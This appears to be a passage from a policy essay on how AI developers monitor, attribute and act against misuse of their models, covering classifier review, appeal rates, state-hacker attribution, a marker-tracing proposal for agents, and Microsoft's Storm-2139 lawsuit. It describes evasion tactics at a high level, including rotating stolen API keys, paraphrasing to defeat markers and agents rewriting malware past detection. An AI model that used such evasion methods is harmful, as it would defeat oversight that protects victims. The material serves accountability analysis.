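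To calculate a rate of misuse, a company would need to count the cases it found, estimate how many it missed, and count the accounts or conversations in which misuse could have happened. It could get all of this by carefully reviewing a random sample of conversations and comparing the results with what its classifiers had flagged. It could publish the result without revealing how the classifiers work, but its reviewers would have to read many conversations that had raised no suspicion.

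### Who finds the incidents that become public

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied detection using incidents that had already become public. They narrowed 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring found the problem in only 24 of these (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

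Mumtaz and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse and scams, so their figure does not mean that companies miss 95% of misuse. Their sample is mostly AI systems that failed or caused harm in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that a public database is likely to miss problems that a company found and fixed quietly. Developers' threat reports have the opposite bias, since they mostly describe what the developers caught.

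The study found a strong link between internal detection and compliance with the law. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the incident reports for signs that the companies had met various standards. Of the 24 incidents found internally, 21 (87.5%) showed full or partial compliance with the EU AI Act's rule that providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release. Of the other 456 incidents, 24 (5.3%) did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

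Selection is a much better explanation for the link between monitoring and compliance. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general, in which case monitoring would be a sign of compliance rather than a cause. The internally detected incidents that reach a public database may also come from unusually open companies. Mumtaz and colleagues raise both possibilities.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly circular. The researchers judged whether a company had complied with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident was detected, so detection by internal monitoring counted as evidence of monitoring. Many of the incidents also predate the EU's adoption of the Act in 2024, so "compliance" often means having done what a later law would require.

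The gap was much smaller, 95.8% against 58.1%, when Mumtaz and colleagues used a voluntary American standard that also covers steps such as withdrawing a faulty system. This comparison is probably fairer, though it too depends partly on signs of monitoring and is still based on 24 incidents. The researchers suggest that companies should put internal monitoring first. That may well be good advice, but the study does not show how much it would improve compliance.

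### The cost to people who have done nothing wrong

A classifier has to examine everyone's conversations, including those of students, novelists and people asking about their health, to find the few accounts writing malware. No human needs to read most of these people's conversations. The intrusion becomes more serious when software flags a conversation and an employee opens it.

Some innocent people will be flagged, because legitimate and malicious requests often look alike. Google describes a Chinese group that posed as security researchers when it asked Gemini to help test American targets for weaknesses. Real security researchers make similar requests. An investigator may have to read more of an account's history to tell real researchers from impostors, so the hardest cases are likely to involve the most reading.

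An account's history can reveal a lot about its user. Some of the workers in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". This was useful evidence, but a reviewer could see an innocent user's tax questions just as easily. In a case from around the Cambodian city of Poipet, OpenAI pointed out that people who carry out scams can themselves be victims of exploitation, since criminal groups in the region trap recruits through debt and coercion.

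Anthropic's appeal figures give a glimpse of how often it gets things wrong. In the first half of 2026 it received about 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine appeals. In the previous six months the share was about 3%. Neither figure is an error rate for bans as a whole. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Some who were wrongly banned may simply have given up. (False alarms about violence can do more damage, since they may bring the police to someone's door.)

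Some of the burden falls on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic now sends higher-risk security requests through a verification programme. This lets defenders and researchers keep using Claude for work its safeguards might otherwise block, but they have to pass the company's checks first.

The benefits are large enough to justify some monitoring. Without it, the people behind those 560 malware accounts could have carried on until a victim noticed. It is harder to say how much monitoring is justified, because the companies do not publish how many conversations their employees read or how many of those turned out to be harmless. A banned user knows about the ban and can appeal, but someone whose conversation an employee read and cleared would usually not know to complain.

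## How companies attribute misuse to people, groups and states

A developer that finds misuse usually knows which account it came from, but may not know who was using the account or whether that person was working for someone else. A headline saying that Chinese state hackers used a chatbot depends on three separate findings: which account was used, which person or group was behind it, and who sponsored them.

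A company can ban an account without knowing who uses it, but the police have to identify a person before they can make an arrest. Naming a government can also affect insurance claims. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2020), describes how insurers have used exclusions for cyberwar to reject claims over NotPetya, a cyberattack that the United States and its allies attributed to the Russian military. The companies making the claims had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

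### How certain an attribution can be

Developers tie a request to an account through a login or an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use the model and is used to bill the customer. To identify the person or group behind the account, investigators look at language, nicknames, working hours, servers and any personal details the user typed. To identify a sponsor, they mostly ask who would want the stolen material, who paid for the operation, and whether it resembles the work of a group that others have already tied to a government.

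In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels, and argue against treating it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in. Operational analysts work out the design of the whole attack and build a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts ask who is responsible and why they did it.

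Investigators can often settle a narrow technical question with log files and code. Inferring a motive takes hypotheses and judgement, so uncertainty tends to grow as the analysis moves from the technical to the political. A long technical appendix may therefore do little to support a claim about a government. The technical and political analyses also influence each other. For example, a hunch about politics can steer the search for technical clues. Rid and Buchanan want senior people to press for other explanations and, in the most serious cases, to have a separate team repeat the whole investigation.

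They also want investigators to say how sure they are, as intelligence agencies do. American agencies distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgement, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst could think Russian involvement is likely but have low confidence because there is little evidence.

The agencies' guide to cyber attribution, which Eichensehr quotes, defines high confidence as "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing and that any case for an alternative is only circumstantial. These definitions use legal phrases, but it isn't clear that the phrases mean what they would mean to a judge, and no court reviews the agencies' assessments. Companies can use the terms "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" without adopting these definitions.

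### Where the chain can break

When someone uses a stolen key, as in the ShinyHunters case, the account may not reveal who they are. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.) The hacktivist used only stolen API keys throughout the month-long campaign, with software that rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Other operators hide behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers or resellers.

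Sometimes a developer can identify the people but not a sponsor. Anthropic traced an espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted foreign governments' networks and collected military documents that would interest Chinese intelligence. But its hands-on break-ins all targeted victims in China, which is odd for a state espionage team. Anthropic did not name a sponsor. The students might have been working for the state, hoping to impress an employer, or both.

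Commercial work can also hide a sponsor. Anthropic found that about 70 supposedly independent news sites shared hosting and a single operator account, and traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The content suggested that the customers had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

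Anthropic concluded that a Russian speaker in the capital of the Central African Republic was working for Politology, an influence organization that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has controlled since late 2023. The investigation began with a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. The group's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved, which is useful support but not a fully independent check, because the same group supplied the tip.

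The Central African operation was also a kind of false flag, an attempt to make an act look like someone else's. Its contracts, scripts and posts made it look like the work of a local radio station. A listener could easily have blamed the wrong country, while Anthropic could see a Russian speaker giving the orders. Developers may not keep this advantage for long, because they have revealed in their threat reports that someone reads the logs. A careful operator now has a reason to leave misleading clues there too.

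Shared tools make groups harder to tell apart. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for running hacking agents, or something derived from it. AI has also given individuals abilities that once required a team. One hacktivist, apparently working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

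The company thinks intent is now the main difference between state and criminal groups. If so, investigators can no longer use code to help tell the two apart and must rely more on motive, which Rid and Buchanan consider one of the hardest things to establish.

### Following one case to Russia

GTG-20006, which Anthropic describes as Russian espionage, shows how the links fit together and which of them an outsider could check.

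Anthropic's own evidence starts with the accounts' activity. The operators had built workflows in which AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. When a security product detected their malware, the agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

Outsiders cannot see any of this, but they can look for its effects. Anthropic named seven pieces of malware, including PowerChrome for Windows and GiftDrop for Android, and published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file hashes that help defenders recognise an intrusion. A security firm with a sample could confirm that the malware exists, and perhaps whom it was used against, but not that Claude had helped to write it. Some indicators may go out of date quickly, because the workflow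 was designed to keep changing the files.

One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". Anyone can search forums and leaked data for the handle, but only Anthropic can show that it belonged to someone using these accounts. The language is weak evidence of state involvement. Another Russian-speaking group in the same report, GTG-50020, stole data from hotel booking platforms and demanded up to $2.5 million. GTG-20006, the espionage group, also broke into hotel businesses, so an investigator who knew only the language and the industry might have confused the two.

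The targets are much stronger evidence. GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. It hijacked WhatsApp accounts and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to install malware on their devices. It was particularly interested in guests connected with Ukraine.

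Some of the thefts point less clearly to espionage. For example, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, which a spy could use but a criminal could also sell. Victims could check Anthropic's account against their own records, but Anthropic does not name them, so other investigators would have to identify them first.

The link to a state sponsor comes largely from other organizations' work. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) attributed the hotel Wi-Fi campaign to a group the company calls Storm-2945 and considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments have attributed Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard.

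This careful phrase means that Anthropic's findings fit the theory, but it leaves open whether anyone would have identified the SVR from the logs alone. Anthropic gives no confidence level and does not discuss the most obvious alternative, Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

Microsoft acknowledged that the hotel campaign resembled a Forest Blizzard operation it had exposed in April. CPO Magazine reported that the security firm ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to Forest Blizzard, and that Microsoft thinks the two groups share tactics but operate independently. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft based its attribution on technical and operational traits that Storm-2945 shared with earlier Midnight Blizzard campaigns. Other security firms could check that comparison against their own records. If Microsoft is wrong, the correct attribution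 would most likely be to another Russian agency.

The two companies' accounts support each other. Microsoft had seen signs of AI-assisted operations from February, but Risky Business, a security podcast and newsletter, complained that Microsoft had not explained how the attackers used AI. Anthropic's logs showed how they used it. Both companies also described device code phishing, which tricks people into approving a sign-in for the attacker. Two unrelated groups would be unlikely to match this closely.

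But Anthropic published after Microsoft, and Microsoft's conclusion could have influenced how Anthropic interpreted its own logs. Both companies also rely on the governments' earlier finding about the SVR, so an error in that finding would affect both attributions. There is a good case that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same group, and a stronger one that the group was spying on Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic's evidence adds less support to the claim about which agency was in charge.

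### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic had revealed much less about an earlier case. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described how a group it called GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

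Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to The Stack. American intelligence agencies would use the phrase "high confidence" only if they saw no reasonable alternative. Beijing denied any involvement, The Express Tribune reported.

The full report describes the attack stage by stage but gives no reason for blaming China. The methods did little to identify the attackers, who relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that anyone can download. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.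 The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there were other reasons he could not disclose.

The overlap in servers is potentially the best of this evidence, and the part readers most needed to see, because other firms could compare the addresses with their own records. Office hours suggest a salaried job and a time zone, but Beijing shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Perth. The holiday is more specific, but one quiet day proves little, and anyone who wanted to look Chinese could take the day off.

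Critics were not all asking for the same thing:

- The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report had no indicators of compromise and gave defenders nothing they could act on.
- Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. She wanted prompts, code samples and failures that would show how much the AI had really contributed.
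- A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the report lacked even a hint about attribution.
- Journalists at BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to their article as it appears in the AI Incident Database.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers, who have models of their own, would use an American company's model and risk being caught. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. The use of an American model could also fit a group that was only pretending to be Chinese, though Saade did not propose this. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations without seeing the evidence.

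Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Some of them may well have checked the attribution, but the public doesn't know who they were or whether they agreed with it.

Anthropic's later publications have filled few of these gaps. Guru and colleagues' count of the group's attack techniques does not identify a sponsor. In the cyber section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic adds no evidence about who was responsible and calls the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. It does not explain the change, which may reflect new doubts or just more cautious wording. But Anthropic has become more open about other cases, and the same report includes indicators for several groups.

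### What victims see and what developers log

In the hotel Wi-Fi case, Microsoft's evidence happened to complement Anthropic's. Often nobody connects a victim's evidence with the developer's, because the victim's records don't show which company's model the attacker used, let alone which account, and the developer may not know that anyone was harmed. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, investigated the same intrusion separately until they connected their findings.

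Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two sets of records while an agent is still active. It has three main steps:

- An authorised body, such as a police agency or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker in something the agent will read. If the agent is running a telephone scam, the body can answer the call. If the agent chooses its own targets, the body has to guess where it will go next and plant the marker there.
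- The body notes when the agent read the marker and asks developers to search their logs for a short period around that time.
- Each developer searches its own logs and looks up the accounts behind any matches. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the result back for further investigation or legal process. The body that asked does not see unrelated users' conversations.

The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number. This works well against an operator who is not trying to hide. In the tests, the researchers recovered every string that reached the model. Some strings were lost before reaching it, for example when software summarised a web page before passing it on.

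A malicious operator can remove strange codes or paraphrase everything the agent reads. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues combine several ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Many callers are angry, so anger alone identifies nobody, but a particular combination of features is rarer. In the tests on conversations, the researchers chose from a list of 30 writing patterns, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five, and the operator does not know which set to remove. The developer counts a session as a match if it contains enough of the chosen patterns, for example three out of five.

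The table shows the share of marked sessions the method found using five features, and the share of unmarked sessions it matched by mistake. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features and rewrites any that appear.

| Setting | No evasion | General paraphrasing | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
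| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting makes the method much less effective on conversations, which are short and may show each feature only once. Using more features helps, and with nine the method still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a scammer would probably need. An operator could instead drop every session suspected of containing a marker, but in one test this discarded 84% of unmarked conversations.

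If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting that requires six of the nine features would cut this to about 20, but it would miss roughly a fifth of the marked conversations even if nobody tried to evade it. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the results as candidates for review, and banning everyone on the list would be reckless.

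Real performance could also be worse than the tests suggest, because the conversations were synthetic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to find.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the operator used a stolen key, the match would lead to the key's owner, who would at least learn of the theft. The method also cannot identify someone who runs a model on their own equipment.

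The proposal assumes that the developer searches honestly and keeps the link between sessions and accounts intact. Chocron and colleagues leave dishonest developers out of scope. The assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a customer, since the developer usually has little reason to protect a scammer. It is much less reasonable when the agent is the developer's own. A public body could test the search by running its own marked agent through an ordinary account and checking whether the developer finds it. This test would catch a careless developer, but it might not catch one that searched properly for every agent except its own.

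### How much evidence to publish

Eichensehr argues that a government that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack should have to publish enough evidence for others to check the claim, either by repeating the analysis or by combining the evidence with their own. She sets the standard of proof at roughly "more likely than not", as long as outsiders can verify the evidence, and would require more proof when the attack or the planned response is severe. She wants this to become a rule of international law. It would bind only states, but she urges companies to follow it too and says many already do.

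Her reasons apply to companies fairly easily. Investigators who must show their work are likely to be more careful. A case that others can check also depends less on the accuser's reputation, and agreement about the facts makes a dispute between governments less likely to escalate.

In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr takes as her model a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant, which accused a unit of the Chinese army of hacking 141 companies and included technical appendices that others could use. After the firm CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, several other firms analysed the malware and agreed, months before the American government publicly confirmed it. Eichensehr calls this an ad hoc form of peer review, in which companies have an incentive to confirm or debunk each other's claims. She would keep this peer review even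 if states set up an international attribution body.

She also sees risks in private attribution. A company gains publicity by accusing a government, and may make the accusation at a bad moment for diplomacy. The American government has reportedly given companies, including Mandiant, information that they used in their reports. An apparently independent confirmation may therefore come from the same source as the original claim.

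The usual argument against publication is that it exposes sources and methods. An attacker who learns which server revealed the operation will stop using it, and investigators may lose track of the group. Rid and Buchanan accept that there are often good reasons for secrecy but think that officials underestimate the benefits of openness. More detail makes an accusation more credible, lets others improve on the analysis, and helps possible victims defend themselves.

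Their examples support both sides. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months. Another espionage group shut down within an hour after the security firm Kaspersky published a report on it. Publication disrupted these operations, but it also ended a chance to watch them.

AI developers have further reasons for caution. Their best evidence is often a conversation, which may contain a victim's stolen data or show an attacker what triggered detection. They also hold the only full copy, so other firms cannot check it as they checked the malware in 2016. But a developer can publish server addresses, malware samples and its reasons for suspecting a sponsor without publishing conversations or explaining its classifiers. Anthropic published some of this for GTG-20006, so it is harder to see why it could not publish any indicators in November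 2025, though there may have been particular reasons in that case.

The published case that GTG-20006 belongs to Midnight Blizzard nearly meets Eichensehr's standard, because other firms can compare Anthropic's details with Microsoft's. The November 2025 accusation against China does not meet it. Anthropic could have come closer, without publishing anything sensitive, by asking the organisations that received its indicators to say publicly whether they agreed.

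## Banning accounts, sharing findings and suing

A company's terms of service let it close an account on its own judgement, without anyone outside the company approving the evidence first. It has to go to court only to gain power over something it doesn't control, such as someone else's website or another company's records.

### From a blocked answer to a closed account

The fastest response is to withhold a single answer. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access to AI models, describes how this works on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Classifiers check the request and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the user sees nothing until the check is complete. Software decides whether to withhold the answer, and if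 it does so by mistake, the user loses one answer.

Microsoft also looks for patterns, such as how often a customer's requests involve harmful content and how serious it is. Customers who handle confidential data can apply to have this monitoring modified, so some accounts may get less scrutiny.

When a user breaks the rules, Anthropic may warn the user, suspend the account or terminate it. Its Safeguards team designs the detection systems and enforces the rules. In its public description, Anthropic says it may act if it learns of a violation, but it gives no standard of proof or timetable. Classifiers can enforce some rules in real time, while human investigators need longer to investigate an organised group. Warnings make more sense for users who may not know the rules than for hackers, who would learn that they are being watched.

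After a ban, Anthropic uses what its investigators found to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. This is slower than closing an account but lasts longer, because the changes also apply to the next account the same person opens. They apply to all other users too, so a security researcher's legitimate requests may start failing, and the researcher would have no ban to appeal.

Victims have the least assurance of being told, because a warning depends on the company recognising that there is a victim and deciding to make contact. Anthropic lists governments, threat intelligence partners and the public as recipients of its findings. It does not mention victims, though it has told some of those its own models affected, including the Philadelphia police. A legal duty to report incidents to a regulator would not necessarily help victims.

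### When the user has another model

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which OpenAI described in February 2026, shows that a ban can achieve little. A user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign and it refused, but the campaign went ahead anyway, and the people behind it were running Chinese models on their own equipment. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* reports that the company banned the user's account, but the ban may have done little more than stop the group from using ChatGPT to edit its status reports.

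A ban also stops the developer from observing the operation. The user's account was apparently still open weeks after the first refusal, and OpenAI learned far more from the later requests than from the first. They were part of the evidence for what the company called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose operators used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden.

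OpenAI may have left the first account open on purpose to watch it, or it may not have noticed the account until later. If it was watching, it alone decided how long to let a suspected operation continue.

Bans probably do the most damage to people who have built a lot around one model. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had built its attack software around Claude Code, and would have had to adapt and retest that software to use another model. A propagandist who only uses a model to polish paragraphs can quickly switch to another one.

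### Passing findings on

A ban is more effective if other companies hear about it. Anthropic gets leads from intelligence partners and later shares findings with them "when relevant". That could mean sending a file hash or a server address, which carries little risk for an innocent person, or sending a user's name. Anthropic's description also doesn't cover how long a partner may keep the information, whether the partner may ban someone because of it, or whether Anthropic sends a correction if the user later wins an appeal.

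Corrections matter because a second ban can look like confirmation of the first, even when the second developer relied on the first developer's word and did not investigate.

A lawsuit is a more public way to share findings, since anyone can read the complaint once the court unseals it. Microsoft's complaint listed aliases, web domains and code repository addresses. It also alleged that one defendant had adapted the same tool to use what appeared to be stolen Google credentials.

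### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly sold access to AI services using other people's credentials. According to the complaint and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), it worked in three steps:

1. Members collected API keys that Microsoft's customers had left exposed in public places.
2. A user typed a request into de3u, a program for making images. De3u sent the request to a relay server, which passed it to Azure in a form that imitated a paying customer's.
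3. Azure returned an image, and the relay saved a copy on a computer at an Amazon address in Virginia. The software could also remove the hidden data that identified Azure as the source.

Microsoft says users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The owners of the stolen keys lost credit they had paid for. Banning their accounts would have punished them again, so Microsoft cancelled the keys and issued new ones. In its complaint, Microsoft says this stopped the fraudulent access after September 2024, but alleges that the defendants kept pursuing the scheme until at least January 2025.

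In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia. It filed under seal, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), and the court made the papers public in January 2025. By then a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the defendants relied on.

The publicity helped the investigation. Some members blamed one another in online discussions, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to incriminate others. Other posts gave out the lawyers' personal details.

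In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants who it alleged had built or run the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It also alleged that an unnamed defendant in Austria had helped run the network and that seven more defendants were users. Three of the seven had apparently used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

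Microsoft dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois because a civil case might interfere with a criminal one. It kept the right to bring the claims again, and said it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

The company asked for several things:

- a permanent order to stop the defendants' conduct
- control of a web domain and the software running through it
- the defendants' profits
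- damages, including triple damages under RICO, a federal law against organised crime

On each of two copyright claims, it also sought $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, as an alternative to proving its actual losses. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

The known results so far are the seizure, the preliminary injunction and the naming of the four defendants. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no coverage after the January 2025 seizure, and neither Microsoft nor Law360 has announced a final judgment. The court has therefore not ruled on whether the four did what Microsoft alleges.

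The legal claims are mostly about harm to Microsoft, including trespass on its computers, interference with its customer contracts and misuse of its trademark, which appeared in the images' hidden data. To sue under the main computer crime law, Microsoft must have lost at least $5,000, and the cost of its own investigation counts towards that. The celebrities are not plaintiffs, and Microsoft kept their names and the images out of its filings to protect them. Stopping the group would help the celebrities too, but any damages would go to Microsoft. This is close to what Shearing and Stenning meant by a "client-defined" mandate.

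### What a court adds, and on what proof

A civil court can order a third party to hand over a website or reveal who rented a server, which a company cannot do through its terms of service. Microsoft says it identified the defendants through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can demand evidence from others.

The proof required is lower than in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. To win a civil case in the United States, a company generally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. Early orders require less:

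- For a temporary restraining order without notice, the company must give sworn evidence that it will suffer irreparable harm before the other side can respond. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it.
- For a preliminary injunction, the company must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the interests of the other side and the public.
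- If the defendants never respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. The court then generally treats the facts in the complaint as admitted, apart from the amount of damages.

Defendants abroad have good reasons not to appear in court, particularly if they are guilty. In a case unrelated to AI, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) gave Microsoft a default judgment and permanent injunction against two John Does after nobody objected to a magistrate judge's recommendation. internetcases' *Computer Crime* reports that Microsoft has since used a restraining order, issued without notice to the defendants, against people accused of selling fraudulent software certificates.

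Virginia is convenient for such cases because organisations there manage the .org and .net domains. Microsoft argued that the Storm-2139 defendants had submitted to the court's authority by using these domains and the Amazon computer. A defendant in Vietnam would have to hire an American lawyer to contest that.

Judges also issue search warrants without hearing from the suspect, and on less proof than a civil trial requires, so the police are not obviously more careful at this early stage. The bigger difference is who chooses the target and controls the case. A company can sue, settle or drop its claims for its own reasons, and it has no duty to bring similar cases for people who are not its customers.

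In June 2026, Google followed Microsoft by filing its first lawsuit over misuse of Gemini. *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026) reports that Google sued "Outsider", a China-based business that allegedly sold phishing kits from $88 a week and created more than 1.5 million fake websites. The suit was part of a joint crackdown with the FBI and telecoms companies, according to *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

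A New York judge barred the group's members from using Gemini "and other artificial intelligence tools" for text message scams, as Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports. Google could have banned them from Gemini on its own, but it needed a court to forbid them to use competitors' models. Members in China may well ignore the order. It is more likely to work through American companies, which can rely on the judge's finding if Google asks them to cut the group off.

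Such lawsuits are still very rare compared with bans. This only weakly supports the expectation that private investigators prefer exclusion to going to court, because many bans are for minor violations that nobody would sue over.

### When the company gets it wrong

In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to give it control of web domains belonging to No-IP, a service with many ordinary customers, because criminals were using some of its addresses. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) reports that No-IP was not notified of the request. No-IP said it had a strict abuse policy and that the seizure had affected "millions of innocent Internet users".

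The court allowed Microsoft to block only the malicious addresses. But Microsoft apparently could not handle all the traffic, and legitimate customers lost service too, according to DShield, a site that tracks internet attacks. No-IP says Microsoft never asked it to block the addresses. If it had, No-IP could have pointed out the risk, or perhaps solved the problem itself.

American courts normally require a company seeking an early injunction to provide security, which covers the losses of any party the court wrongly restrains. This protection was not designed for No-IP's customers, who, unlike No-IP, were not parties to the case.

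Small errors that a defence lawyer would probably notice can also survive when nobody is there to object. The Storm-2139 complaint spells one domain both "aitism.net" and "atism.net", and uses the second spelling in its request for the court to secure the domain.

Naming the wrong person would be more serious. Microsoft's announcement includes a screenshot of an anonymous post that gave a real name for the alias "Fiz" and pointed to a LinkedIn profile. Microsoft may have had much better evidence, but it does not explain in the announcement how it confirmed the name. An innocent person would have had to clear his name in a foreign court after the accusation had spread.

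Wrongful bans do less damage individually, but there are far more of them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three general grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which could be a problem if a thief has taken over the account. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. People with consumer accounts can still export their data after a ban for violating the usage policy.

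The Safeguards team enforces the rules and also investigates appeals. A different employee may review each case, but this procedure doesn't give the user an independent reviewer.

Anthropic has published appeal figures since the second half of 2024, when it overturned about 4% of the bans that users appealed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
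| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans that Anthropic overturned rose about 25-fold, much faster than the number it imposed. The company may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to grant appeals. Some appeals may also have carried over from one period to the next.

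### What EU law gives a banned user

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some users stronger rights than these terms do. Under Article 17, a company that restricts or closes an account because of something the user provided must give specific reasons, including the facts and the rule it relied on. It must also say whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Article 20 requires a free complaints system that stays open to the user for at least six months and has qualified staff supervising its decisions. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding.

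These rights cover AI chat services only in part. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversations somewhat resembles a hosting service, so it is reasonable to argue that Article 17 applies. But it would not cover a ban unrelated to content, such as one for signing up from a country the service doesn't allow.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public. Both articles exempt most small companies. Private chats are not shared with the public, so they probably fall outside both articles. A feature that lets users publish their chats or creations is more likely to be covered. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and its published overview mentions acting against accounts and blocking web addresses in search results.

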